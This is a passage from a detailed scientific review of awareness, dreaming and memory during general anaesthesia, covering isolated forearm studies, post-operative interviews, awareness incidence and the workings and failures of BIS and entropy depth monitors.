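The lack of spontaneous movement is weaker evidence for a detached state than it first appears. Patients in these studies expect to move their hand when someone asks. Pandit adds in his 2025 article that the frequent commands leave little time for any other movement, and he predicts that patients left undisturbed would occasionally move on their own. If so, much of the original reason for proposing a detached state disappears. In the same article, he declines to say whether the movements are voluntary or a sign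 of consciousness.

A patient might obey a command without experiencing anything. People do many familiar things without attending to them, and squeezing a hand on request is simple and, for these patients, rehearsed. The nonsense test leaves some room for this explanation. But if any instruction automatically produced a squeeze, the pain question should have produced one in all 12 responders in the 2017 cohort, and it did so in only five. Some of the other seven may have become unresponsive again before the question, either on their own or because the anaesthetist gave more drug. Even so, a selective answer about one's own pain is hard to explain without experience, so connected consciousness is much the best explanation for patients who gave one. It is also the most likely explanation for a patient who squeezed once and did nothing more, though this is less certain.

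The patients' lack of recall does not help distinguish between these explanations. A fully aware patient might forget because of the drugs, a detached one might forget because the events seemed unimportant, and one who experienced nothing would have nothing to remember.

Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024), in *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, looked for brain differences between people who responded under anaesthesia and those who did not. They gave 25 healthy volunteers an opioid, a muscle relaxant and propofol, lowered the propofol, applied a painful stimulus and asked questions. Ten volunteers responded. In brain scans after the stimulus, the responders had stronger connections than the others between hearing and movement areas, and between the thalamus and the default mode network, a set of regions active when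 attention turns inward. Montupil and colleagues take this as a sign of preserved thinking. However, an automatic response would also need a link between hearing and movement, so the scans do not rule out that explanation.

### Whether paralysis itself rouses the patient

Pandit now puts more weight on a different puzzle. Patients who have had no relaxant often move during surgery if the anaesthetic is light, but he knows of no report of such a patient obeying a command. Two observational studies tested this in a total of 300 patients, and none responded, although their BIS values were around 50 to 60, as in many forearm studies. The more recent study is Pandit (2025), *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"*.

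His explanation is that paralysis rouses the brain. Surgery stimulates lower brain centres, which signal the muscles to move and send a copy of the signal to the cortex. If the muscles move, the sensations that return match the copy and the cortex is not roused. If a muscle relaxant blocks the movement, the mismatch rouses the cortex. In the forearm test most of the body cannot move, so the patient is roused enough to follow a command, and moving the free hand then reduces the mismatch.

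Pandit admits that critics could call this a "theory of convenience" devised after the fact, and that it does not yet make a testable prediction. The contrast it rests on applies only to patients during operations, since Pavone's volunteers, who had no surgery, pressed a button on command at low doses of sevoflurane. The unparalysed patients in Pandit's studies were breathing for themselves, many presumably through a device that sits above the vocal cords, so they may have escaped the stimulus of intubation. A fair test would compare patients on the same drugs, at the same doses and with the same stimulus, with and without a relaxant. Until someone does this, it is unsafe to apply the 5% and 11% figures to patients who receive no relaxant.

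### What the absence of a response shows

Pandit considers a lack of response the most useful result of the test. He argues that a patient who neither moves spontaneously nor obeys repeated commands is adequately anaesthetised, however low the dose. This is a reasonable guide to whether the anaesthetist needs to give more drug, but too strong a claim about what the patient is experiencing.

Linassi and colleagues point out that a patient may hear the instruction but be unable to squeeze, especially if the forearm is weak or the team has isolated the non-dominant arm. A nerve monitor can show that the muscles work, but not that the patient could select and start the movement. The 2017 cohort paper also describes its 4.6% as a conservative estimate of connected consciousness. The test also cannot show how many of the other 95% of patients in that cohort were dreaming.

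One entry in the meta-analysis is probably a mistake. Its table lists five patients with explicit recall in the study of 68 gynaecological patients where nobody responded, but that study's title reports an absence of memory for events during surgery. If the entry were correct, it would be strong evidence of missed awareness.

### Trying to prevent responses

*ConsCIOUS-3*, a trial protocol (Sanders, Booth and Kramer, 2022), describes a survey in which 60% of the public thought it unacceptable to be aware during surgery, even without remembering it. The protocol also suggests why standard drugs sometimes fail to prevent this awareness. Propofol and the volatile anaesthetics do relatively little to suppress the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that releases noradrenaline, which helps direct attention to events outside the body. Adding dexmedetomidine, which reduces noradrenaline release,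 might therefore keep patients disconnected from their surroundings during intubation.

The trial randomly assigned 52 patients aged 18 to 40 to receive dexmedetomidine or salt water before propofol. It finished collecting data in March 2024, according to its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, ANZCTR's *ConsCIOUS-3* (2022). Its main outcome was the rise in BIS after intubation, and hand squeezes were a secondary outcome. The trial was too small to settle whether dexmedetomidine prevents responses. At the 11% rate found in young adults, about three of the 26 patients given salt water would respond, so even if the drug stopped every response, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

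## What people report after waking

A hand squeeze can reveal a patient who is aware of the operating room, but not one who is dreaming. Researchers have to wake people, or wait until they wake, and then ask whether they dreamed. How many report dreaming depends a good deal on when the interviewer asks and how the question is worded.

### Interviews after surgery

The most common interview is a modified version of one that Brice, Hetherington and Utting published in 1970. The interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, anything in between, any dreams, and the worst thing about the operation. According to *Detection method of intraoperative awareness*, researchers usually ask the questions in two or three separate interviews. Brice's team defined a dream as any experience, other than awareness, that the patient could recall and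 believed had happened between the start of anaesthesia and the first moment of consciousness afterwards.

*Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies from 1921 to 2024, with 87,866 participants. In large clinical trials, typically 3% to 8% of patients recalled a dream, while in experiments with volunteers the figure was often 40% to 80%. Only 13 of the 141 clinical studies defined dreaming, and a fifth of the clinical studies in adults did not report how the researchers had asked about it.

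Most clinical studies of volatile anaesthetics found dream recall rates between 3% and 8%, although the full range was 0% to 60%. Volunteers given sevoflurane recalled dreams in 11.4% of cases in one experiment and 60% in another. Patients tend to recall fewer dreams after volatile anaesthetics than after propofol, and ketamine has the highest rates. Fewer reports after sevoflurane could mean that patients dream less or that they remember their dreams less well.

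The dreams are mostly pleasant and ordinary, about family, work, holidays or the beach. Of the 90 adult clinical studies that described content or mood, only nine found more unpleasant dreams than pleasant ones. Dreams about surgery or the hospital are also common and usually positive.

Patients are less likely to report dreams when they are interviewed later. Two studies found more dream recall when staff asked immediately after removing the breathing tube than in the recovery room. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* cites studies in which 22% to 28% of patients remembered a dream when interviewed straight after general anaesthesia without ketamine, several times the usual figure in large trials.

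In three of four studies, patients also recalled more dreams when staff encouraged them to imagine a favourite place before anaesthesia. Sikka and colleagues later combined this kind of suggestion with propofol, an EEG-guided awakening, little disturbance beforehand and an immediate interview, and 93% of patients recalled a dream. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from better memory. Suggestion may also produce dreams that would not otherwise have occurred, or make people more willing to call a vague impression a dream.

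Sikka and colleagues attribute the gap between trials and experiments mainly to fragile memory. This probably explains part of it, given the effect of delay. But volunteers also tend to receive less anaesthetic than surgical patients, and usually only one drug, so they may really dream more.

### Whether a dream means too little anaesthetic

Some anaesthetists have treated a reported dream as a warning that the patient was nearly awake. Sikka and colleagues conclude that dream recall is not associated with awareness during surgery, but their evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Their table of outcomes lists one of the studies they cite, with 6,991 patients, as having found more awareness among dreamers, and there they grade the evidence as insufficient.

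The evidence on depth is more convincing. Eleven clinical studies compared BIS scores during anaesthesia in patients who did and did not recall a dream. Seven found no clear difference, and four found lower scores in the dreamers, which would mean deeper anaesthesia. The BIS is an imperfect measure, but if patients dreamed mainly when they were close to waking, at least some of these studies should have found higher scores in the dreamers.

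### Waking volunteers during a steady infusion

Researchers in Turku, Finland, woke people while the drug was still running, to get reports closer to the experience. Annalotta Scheinin and colleagues, in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, and Katja Valli and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on anaesthesia and sleep, both describe the experiment. Thirty-nine healthy men aged 20 to 30 received either propofol or dexmedetomidine in increasing doses. At each dose, the men heard ten recorded sentences and squeezed one handle if the last word made sense and another if it did not. The researchers counted a man as unresponsive if he squeezed neither handle for any of the ten.

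The researchers then held the infusion steady for at least 13 minutes, called each man by name and, if necessary, shook his shoulder. Thirteen of 19 men on propofol and 16 of 20 on dexmedetomidine woke up enough to answer. A researcher immediately asked "Did you have a dream?" and held a full interview about seven and a half minutes later, after a brain scan. The men were then left alone, and those who became unresponsive again went through the same procedure. Finally, the team raised the dose by half, stopped the infusion and interviewed the men as they recovered.

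In the full interview, the researchers asked separately about dreams, about anything related to the room or the situation, and about anything the man had heard or felt. Two judges sorted the answers into categories:

- **Dreaming** was content that came purely from the man's own mind and had nothing to do with the laboratory.
- **Memory incorporation** was content about people, objects or events in the laboratory that he had already encountered before becoming unresponsive.
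- **Awareness** was content about something that happened in the session and that he could not have expected.

One man reported that his girlfriend sat beside him on the scanner bed while they talked about holiday plans. His report counted as both memory incorporation, because of the bed, and dreaming, because of the girlfriend. The last three rows below overlap because one report could fall into more than one category.

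| Content of the report | Interviews, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Nothing recalled | 16 (21%) |
| A strong impression of having experienced something, but no details | 7 (9%) |
| Specific content | 53 (70%) |
| Dreaming | 33 (43%) |
| Memory incorporation | 47 (62%) |
| Awareness | 3 (4%) |

Scheinin and colleagues report experiences in 80% of interviews, a figure that includes men who had an impression but no details. The proportion with a dream in the ordinary sense was 43%. Twenty of the 53 reports with specific content contained material from the laboratory but no dream. This material could be memories replayed during unresponsiveness, or real perceptions of the room that happened to match what the man already knew. If some were perceptions, the 4% figure for awareness is too low.

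Thirty-one of the 76 interviews took place after the higher dose had been stopped, rather than during a steady infusion. The delay was typically 15 minutes for propofol and 32 for dexmedetomidine. Excluding these interviews makes little difference. Of the remaining 45, 31 (69%) had specific content and 17 (38%) included a dream.

Some answers changed in the seven and a half minutes between the first question and the full interview. In five cases, a man who had first said yes could no longer recall any content; in nine, a man who had been unsure described a dream; and in 15, a man who had said no described something that the judges classed as memory incorporation. Valli and colleagues suggest that in the last 15 cases the men may have taken "dream" to mean something stranger than lying in a scanner, that the direct question about the room may have prompted such answers, or that the men may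 have drifted off during the scan and reported what they experienced then.

The same men later slept in the scanner, and researchers woke them from non-REM sleep. The men described specific content after 64% of 73 awakenings, close to the 70% for the drugs. Experience therefore seems about as common during unresponsiveness at these doses as during non-REM sleep. However, Valli and colleagues liken the doses to mild or moderate sedation, and the men who could not be woken during the steady infusion had more drug in their blood. On propofol, their median concentration was 2.11 micrograms per millilitre, compared with 1.20 in the men who woke. The first round of interviews therefore left out the most deeply affected volunteers.

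### Remembering the operation

A few patients remember the surgery itself, which anaesthetists call accidental awareness. Estimates of how often this happens differ by a factor of nearly 50, largely because researchers use different methods to find cases.

Direct questioning gives higher figures for awareness. In *Patient reported outcome of adult perioperative anaesthesia in the United Kingdom*, Walker, Bell and colleagues surveyed adults who had non-obstetric surgery at 257 hospitals over two days in May 2014. Within 24 hours of surgery, 15,040 patients answered a modified Brice questionnaire, including 12,674 who had received a general anaesthetic. The researchers followed up anyone who remembered something between going to sleep and waking, or who named awareness as the worst part of the experience. A local investigator and two independent assessors judged each case, and found one case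 of awareness per 800 general anaesthetics. Trials designed to measure awareness have found more. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* gives an average across several trials of 0.25% for definite cases, or one in 400, and a further 0.32% for possible cases.

The rate is far lower when researchers wait for patients to come forward. The Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), a study across the UK and Ireland, collected spontaneous reports and compared them with the estimated number of general anaesthetics given. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness due to errors* gives the resulting rate as one in 19,600. Before the audit, O'Sullivan, Jonker and colleagues asked UK anaesthetists how many new cases they had learned of in 2011. The 7,125 who replied knew of 153, or about one in 15,400 anaesthetics.

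Patients who remember part of an operation may not report it because they are embarrassed, don't find it important, or never see the anaesthetist again. Asking general questions does not help much. An earlier comparison, cited in *Detection method of intraoperative awareness*, found five times as much awareness with the modified Brice interview as with questions about whether patients were satisfied with their anaesthetic. Direct questions can also produce false cases, since a patient may mistake a dream or a moment in the recovery room for the operation, but expert review should remove many of these. One in 800 is therefore the better estimate of how many patients remember something, while one in 19,600 is closer to how many report it unprompted.

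NAP5 missed many cases of awareness. Of those it recorded, two thirds arose while patients were going under or waking up, not during the main part of the operation. Pandit gives the rate as one in 8,000 with a muscle relaxant and one in 136,000 without. He adds that patients found being unable to move more distressing than pain, and that only those who had received a relaxant suffered psychological trauma. Part of the difference in rates may come from reporting, because patients are more likely to complain about a frightening experience than a neutral one.

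The latest randomised comparison of anaesthetic drugs is too small to show which carries the higher risk of awareness. In *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery*, Jhanji, Booth and colleagues (2026) assigned about 2,500 patients aged 50 or over to propofol or a vapour and asked them the modified Brice questions 3 and 30 days after surgery. They found two certain or probable cases of awareness, both in patients given propofol. If the risks were equal, both cases would fall in the propofol group a quarter of the time. *Trajectories of Recovery after Intravenous propofol versus inhaled VolatilE anaesthesia (THRIVE)* (2025) describes a large American trial that should give a firmer answer, since awareness is one of its main outcomes.

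### The amnesia problem

All of these rates are based on what people remember, and anaesthetics impair memory at doses that leave people able to respond. Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025), in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*, measured this in 25 volunteers. Before and during light propofol sedation, the volunteers heard words and pressed a button to show whether each referred to something living. At least half an hour after the infusion ended, they heard a mixture of old and new words and had to pick out the old ones.

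During sedation, most volunteers kept answering. Half of them missed no more than 2.5% of the words, and mistakes did not increase significantly, although answers took about a tenth of a second longer. Later, however, the volunteers recognised the words only slightly better than by guessing. The memory score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of old words a person recognises, F is the share of new words they wrongly accept, and z converts a share into standard deviations. Guessing gives zero. The average score fell from 1.00 for words heard before the drug to 0.264 for words heard during it. A score of 1.00 corresponds, for example, to recognising 69% of the old words and wrongly accepting 31% of the new ones, and a score of 0.264 to about 55% and 45%.

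The volunteers' average blood concentration of propofol was 0.70 micrograms per millilitre, about half that of the Turku men when they first became unresponsive. So at some doses a person can understand a word, make a decision about it and press the right button, but later have almost no memory of hearing it.

This makes a negative answer hard to interpret. Leaving false reports aside, the proportion of patients who report a dream is the proportion who dream multiplied by the proportion of dreamers who can report it when asked. A rate of 5% could mean that 5% of patients dream and all of them remember, that half dream and a tenth of those remember, or that all dream and one in 20 remembers.

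The isolated forearm studies give some idea of *m* for experience of the surroundings. In the 2017 cohort and ConsCIOUS2, nobody who squeezed a hand remembered the commands afterwards. *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, a review, reports the same for almost all published cases of responsiveness during surgery. *m* must therefore be close to zero for these brief episodes. In the 2017 cohort, 4.6% of patients responded, but only about 0.1% of patients in the UK survey remembered anything, so patients probably don't remember the great majority of their connected experiences.

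Nobody can estimate *m* for dreams in the same way, because a dreaming patient gives no outward sign to compare with the later report. Valli and colleagues therefore do not count even their own "nothing recalled" interviews as unconsciousness, and claim only that the men interviewed had no memory of the period.

Comparing the two drugs gives a rough check on whether forgetting explains most of the empty reports in Turku. Lindsay and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which light doses of propofol caused severe amnesia and dexmedetomidine only mild amnesia. If forgetting were the main explanation, the men on propofol should have reported clearly less. They described specific content in 73% of interviews, compared with 67% for dexmedetomidine, but they also more often recalled nothing at all (27% compared with 17%). There were too few interviews for either difference to mean much.

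### Dreams that begin during waking

Interviews after waking can also overstate how much people experience under anaesthesia. A patient who reports a dream on waking may have had it in the last minute or two, as the drug wore off, rather than during the operation.

Several findings fit this idea. In two studies, patients who recalled dreams had higher BIS scores on waking than those who did not. Sikka and colleagues also describe a 2009 EEG study in which dreamers had more fast activity, at about 30 Hz, in the last minute or two before waking, and fewer of the slower rhythms typical of light sleep. However, the dreamers also had more fast activity 13 to 17 minutes before waking.

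Eleven of 12 studies found no relationship between the length of the anaesthetic and dream recall. This suggests that reports come mostly from a short period at the end, since patients who dreamt throughout and remembered it all should report more dreams after longer operations. Patients may dream only in that period, or they may dream for hours and forget all but the last few minutes.

### What each design can settle

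No interview after surgery, whether on waking or a month later, can distinguish between these explanations. Patients report more dreams when asked sooner, but they have still passed through every lighter level of anaesthesia before answering. Interviewing more patients or asking better questions would make the reported rate more precise, but would not show when the dreams occurred.

Waking people during a steady infusion narrows the gap. Because the dose stays the same, a dream cannot be caused by the drug wearing off, although calling someone's name might still provoke a brief one. People questioned immediately also have to recall only the last few moments. Lindsay and colleagues attribute propofol's amnesia mainly to a failure to consolidate new memories, not a failure to take things in, so a person may be able to report what was in mind a few seconds earlier, before the memory is lost.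 This advantage shrinks with every minute of delay, which is a weakness of the full interviews in Turku.

Cecconi, Montupil and colleagues (2024), in *Study protocol*, plan a version that addresses some of these weaknesses. They will play sounds to volunteers who are unresponsive on propofol, wake them and ask what they were experiencing and whether they noticed the sounds. A volunteer who describes the sounds must have perceived them during the unresponsive period, so the researchers can date that experience without relying on the volunteer's sense of time, though they cannot date a dream with no outside content this way.

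The plan also shows why the method cannot be used to study surgical anaesthesia. If a volunteer does not wake to a voice, a shake or a pinch, the researchers will lower the propofol until the volunteer wakes, and lower it further if the volunteer's speech is unintelligible. A pinch would not wake the 40-year-old man at a dose of sevoflurane meant to keep him still during surgery. The anaesthetist would have to let the concentration fall before the man could answer, and his report might then describe the lighter state instead of his state during the operation.

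## How depth-of-anaesthesia monitors work and where they fail

An EEG monitor can record from the 40-year-old man's brain throughout surgery without waking him. The best-known monitor computes the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from about 100 in an alert person to 0 when the EEG is flat. The usual target for surgery is 40 to 60. *Processed EEG for personalized dosing of anesthetics during general anesthesia* reports that the monitor was approved for clinical use in 1996.

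The manufacturer never published the full formula for the bispectral index. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, used machine learning to infer it from the records of 5,427 patients. Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, worked directly from the machine code of a dismantled A-2000 monitor and rewrote it as a readable program. On EEG from 12 surgical patients, the program's scores differed from the monitor's by a quarter of a point on average, with a correlation of 0.997, which is close enough to settle how the A-2000 works.

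### From forehead signal to score

Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, explain a simplified version of the calculation:

1. The monitor samples the voltage about 256 times a second and cuts the recording into overlapping segments of about two seconds. It discards segments with recognisable interference, such as eye blinks or noise from surgical equipment.
2. A Fourier transform expresses each segment as a sum of sine waves. The power at each frequency is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so a wave twice as tall has four times the power.
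3. The monitor averages the power over the last 30 to 60 seconds and computes three ratios between frequency bands.
4. It rescales the ratios and blends them into a provisional score.
5. It lowers the score if the EEG shows burst suppression.

The three ratios are:

- **Beta ratio** = log (power at 30–47 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz)
- **Normalised gamma** = log (power at 40–47 Hz ÷ power at 0.5–47 Hz)
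- **Delta ratio** = log (power at 0.5–4 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz)

As a patient becomes anaesthetised, EEG power above 30 Hz falls and power at 11–20 Hz rises, so the beta ratio and normalised gamma both drop. Normalised gamma keeps dropping as large slow waves add to the total power. If the rescaled beta ratio is the lower of the two, the monitor uses it. Otherwise the monitor mixes the two in proportions set by the delta ratio, giving normalised gamma more weight when slow waves are strong.

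The correction for burst suppression uses the suppression ratio (SR), the percentage of the last 63 seconds in which the EEG was nearly silent. Once SR passes 50%, the frequency bands no longer affect the score, and BIS = 50 − SR/2. An EEG that is silent 60% of the time gives a BIS of 20, and a completely silent one gives 0.

None of this is bispectral analysis, which measures whether waves of different frequencies keep a fixed timing relative to each other. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia*, an older account, describes it as the main component of the monitor's score, but Connor found that the score does not appear to depend on it at all. According to Schuller and Ly, the monitor discards the timing information this analysis needs immediately after the Fourier transform.

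GE's Entropy monitor summarises the same kind of spectrum differently. Divide the spectrum into N bands, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be each band's share of the total power. The normalised spectral entropy is then

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N) ÷ ln N

With four bands of equal power, every share is 0.25 and S is 1. If one band has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the sum in brackets is −0.168. Dividing 0.168 by ln 4 (1.386) gives an S of about 0.12. The monitor turns this quantity into two scores, State Entropy (0 to 91, from frequencies of 0.8 to 32 Hz) and Response Entropy (0 to 100, from 0.8 to 47 Hz).

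Spectral entropy measures how evenly the signal's power is spread across frequencies, not how random the signal is. Anaesthesia lowers the score by concentrating power in slow and alpha waves.

### How the scale got its numbers

The developers of BIS chose the combination of ratios that best matched the people and drugs in their own data, so a score of 50 does not correspond to a fixed physical quantity. The 1997 calibration study, *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory*, compared BIS with drug concentration and level of sedation in 72 volunteers. They received stepped doses of propofol, isoflurane, midazolam or the opioid alfentanil, but not sevoflurane.

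Schuller and Ly report that even among the calibration volunteers, some no longer responded to a voice at a score of 75, while others still responded at 51. About 15% of those on low doses of propofol, midazolam or isoflurane responded at scores between 50 and 60. The calibration study suggested that a patient was probably unconscious below 50, not below 60. Kaskinoro, Maksimow and colleagues (2011) later tested 30 young men, ten of them on sevoflurane, and found that BIS and entropy values varied widely among them when they stopped responding.

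A scale built this way tracks doses and responses, so there is no reason to expect it to detect dreams. Wehrman, Schuller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state*. They gave 70 volunteers propofol or dexmedetomidine, woke them periodically to ask what they had just been experiencing, and calculated BIS scores from 1,381 EEG recordings.

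| State | Average BIS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, before the drug | 95.1 | 3.5 |
| Connected consciousness, on the drug | 84.0 | 10.9 |
| Disconnected consciousness | 70.0 | 16.9 |
| Unconsciousness | 68.1 | 16.1 |

Average scores for dreamers and people with no experience to report differed by two points, while scores within each group typically varied by 16 or 17. Wehrman and colleagues still report telling the two states apart with 74% accuracy. That is probably less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the more common state can also be right most of the time. Some of the "unconscious" volunteers may have had an experience and forgotten it, which would make a real difference harder to detect. The scores also came from a shortened version of Connor's program, which matches the real monitor less closely than the full version does (a correlation of 0.94). But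 nothing here suggests that an anaesthetist could tell from a score of 69 whether a patient was dreaming.

In these volunteers, BIS followed the blood concentration of both drugs, which can rise steadily whether experience fades, stops abruptly or has already stopped. A steady fall in BIS from 95 to 45 therefore does not show that experience faded gradually.

Averaging also smooths the number. If the EEG switched instantly from a pattern scored 90 to one scored 50, a simple 30-second average would read 70 after 15 seconds, although the brain was never in a state scored 70. At the bottom of the scale, a fall from 20 to 10 means only that the EEG is silent 80% of the time instead of 60%.

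Patients with the same score can be anaesthetised to different degrees. Schuller and Ly compare a patient on propofol alone with one on more than 1.5 MAC of sevoflurane, both in burst suppression half the time and with a BIS in the low 20s. When a tube went into the windpipe, the patient on propofol would move and have a surge in blood pressure, while the patient on sevoflurane would lie still with little change in blood pressure.

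### Trials of awareness prevention

A crude number can still be useful if anaesthetists can use it to tell when a patient is about to wake up. Four large trials tested whether BIS monitoring reduces the number of patients who remember their surgery. Paul Myles and colleagues ran B-Aware, Michael Avidan and colleagues ran B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, and George Mashour and colleagues ran the Michigan Awareness Control Study. The first three trials recruited patients at high risk of awareness, while the Michigan trial recruited surgical patients in general.

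| Trial | Patients recruited | BIS compared with | Definite awareness, BIS group | Definite awareness, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware (2004) | 2,463 | Routine care | 2 | 11 |
| B-Unaware (2008) | 2,000 | End-tidal alarm | 2 | 2 |
| BAG-RECALL (2011) | 6,041 | End-tidal alarm | 7 | 2 |
| Michigan (2012) | 21,601 | End-tidal alert | 8 | 11 |

In B-Aware, BIS monitoring prevented about one case of awareness for every 138 patients monitored, but the control group had only routine care. In Avidan's trials, an alarm sounded if the end-tidal concentration of a control patient's anaesthetic vapour fell below 0.7 MAC, about twice the concentration at which Katoh's patients opened their eyes. The Michigan trial alerted anaesthetists when the dose fell below 0.5 MAC. BIS showed no advantage over these alarms. Avidan's trials and the Michigan trial together had 17 definite cases with BIS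 and 15 with end-tidal alarms, in about 13,000 patients each.

Brain monitors and gas alarms probably catch the same mistake. Many cases of awareness happen because the patient is getting too little drug, perhaps because a vaporiser has run empty or someone has turned the dose down. A brain monitor can detect this from the EEG, and a gas alarm can detect it by measuring the gas. B-Aware therefore showed that monitoring for underdosing is better than not monitoring for it, but not that an EEG score detects something about consciousness that measuring the dose would miss.

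The Michigan data are consistent with this. Some patients in the BIS group had no usable BIS readings, so in effect they had no alarm of either kind. Definite or possible awareness was about a fifth as common in patients with working BIS monitoring as in these patients. Mashour's team made this comparison after the fact and it was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. A 2019 Cochrane review found the same pattern in a larger set of trials, with BIS reducing awareness compared with clinical signs alone but making no clear difference compared with end-tidal monitoring.

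All these trials counted explicit recall. Nearly everyone who squeezes a hand during anaesthesia forgets it, so the results could look almost the same whether a monitor halved the number of patients who feel the operation or didn't reduce it at all.

Some patients were aware despite a score in the target range. Schuller and Ly describe a B-Aware patient who was fully aware and remembered it, although the BIS never rose above 55. They also count three cases of awareness with scores below 60 in B-Unaware and five in BAG-RECALL.

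### Awake volunteers with anaesthetic scores

In an awake person, more than 90% of the scalp signal above 30 Hz comes from muscle rather than the brain. Both the beta ratio and normalised gamma depend on power in that range. A muscle relaxant should therefore lower the BIS of someone who is awake.

Messner, Beese and colleagues (2003) gave three volunteers muscle relaxants and no other drug. As their facial muscle activity disappeared, BIS fell as low as 33. When one volunteer repeated the experiment, BIS fell to 9, a score that normally accompanies a nearly silent EEG.

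Peter Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers and two newer monitors. The volunteers communicated by the isolated forearm technique. BIS dropped to about 80 almost at once, then fell sharply several minutes later. The lowest scores on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers' scores stayed below 60 for several minutes. The scores did not recover until the volunteers could move again.

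In the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an anaesthetist who defends BIS points out that typical scores were higher, with medians of 66 with the relaxant suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium, and that the conventional EEG recorded at the same time looked unchanged apart from the missing muscle and eye signals. The EEG observation weakens the case for the monitor more than the higher scores strengthen it, because the recording contained evidence of wakefulness that the BIS calculation lost.

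Other devices have the same problem. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023) played the volunteers' recordings into an Entropy monitor, and its scores also fell to levels typical of anaesthesia. They tested a third brand in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025), and its scores were misleadingly low too.

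The blog post correctly objects that Connor's reconstruction contains no step that deliberately uses muscle activity, but this makes little practical difference. The program measures power at 30 to 47 Hz, and muscle supplies most of that power in an awake person. A low score means least in patients who cannot move to raise the alarm, and they are the ones who most need a monitor. Scores are also unreliable in patients who are less than fully awake, as the overlapping scores in the forearm studies show.

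### Ketamine, age and delay

Ketamine causes the opposite error. It increases fast EEG activity, so BIS can rise as anaesthesia deepens. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* describes patients on steady propofol with a BIS near 40. Their average BIS rose to 63.5 after 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine, but after 0.2 mg/kg it was 42.0, no different from the average after saline.

Ketamine also raises BIS under sevoflurane. An hour into an infusion of esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, at 0.25 mg/kg per hour, BIS had risen by about 12 points and was above 60 in 54% of patients. An anaesthetist relying on BIS would give more vapour unnecessarily. This happened in a randomised trial comparing hourly ketamine injections with a continuous infusion. The injections raised BIS more, and those patients received more vapour to keep BIS under 60.

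The vivid experiences people have on ketamine don't show that the high scores reflect experience, because Wehrman's volunteers on other drugs could dream at the same scores as people who reported no experiences.

Old age also raises scores, even though older patients need less anaesthetic. Some never produce the large slow waves that lower the score, and a small increase in dose can take them straight into burst suppression. The formulas don't adjust for age, and most of the calibration volunteers were young and healthy. Turning up the sevoflurane to bring an 80-year-old's BIS down to 50 could therefore cause an overdose.

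BIS scores also lag behind changes in the brain. Humphreys (2024), in *Making processed EEG work in perioperative practice*, puts the delay at 15 to 30 seconds and says it differs between going under and waking up because the monitor changes how it weights its ratios. Schuller and Ly report that features from the previous four minutes can affect which ratio the monitor uses, and that EEG from up to 20 minutes earlier can change its threshold for burst suppression. This may be why the paralysed volunteers' scores fell in two stages. It also makes BIS a poor guide to exactly when someone stopped or resumed responding.

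Monitors are also inconsistent. Readings from two identical monitors on one patient can differ by more than 10 points. Researchers used five brands of monitor to analyse replayed EEG recordings that indicated inadequate anaesthesia, and the readings differed enough to affect treatment in 70% of cases.

### Attempts to recognise awake paralysis

Most proposed EEG measures of consciousness come from comparing awake people with anaesthetised or sleeping ones. These groups also differ in muscle tone, so a measure could tell them apart by detecting muscle activity instead of consciousness. Halder, Juel and colleagues separated the two effects in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* by recording six volunteers awake, awake but fully paralysed, and paralysed under deep propofol sedation.

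For each measure, they trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary waking from sedation. They then gave it five-second recordings, including some from awake paralysis, of a volunteer whose data it had not trained on. Several measures had told waking from sedation almost perfectly. Awake paralysis was another matter:

| Measure | What it captures | Awake-paralysed recordings classed as aware |
|---|---|---|
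| Alpha power | Strength of the alpha rhythm | 93% |
| Spectral edge frequency | Frequency below which 95% of the power lies | 4% |
| Permutation entropy | Variety in the order of rises and falls | 3% |
| Gamma power | Strength of the fastest waves | 1% |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Number of distinct patterns in the signal | 0% |

Lempel-Ziv complexity averaged 0.84 in ordinary waking, 0.62 in awake paralysis and 0.55 in sedation. Paralysis alone, with no change in consciousness, accounted for about three quarters of the drop from waking to sedation. Studies that used this measure on unparalysed people and attributed the whole difference to consciousness may therefore have overstated its effect.

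Alpha power probably did well because the alpha rhythm lies mostly below the frequencies where muscle activity dominates. But the test had only six volunteers, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. It is also unlikely to work for every drug. Ketamine reduces alpha, and Halder and colleagues cite a finding that 4% of patients on sevoflurane or desflurane show no alpha.

In a wider search of 55 measures, two that used only the spectrum from 1 to 20 Hz classified 95% and 93% of all recordings correctly. Both need testing on new data, since the best of 55 measures tried in six people will look good partly by luck. Halder's team also could not confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, only that they remembered nothing.

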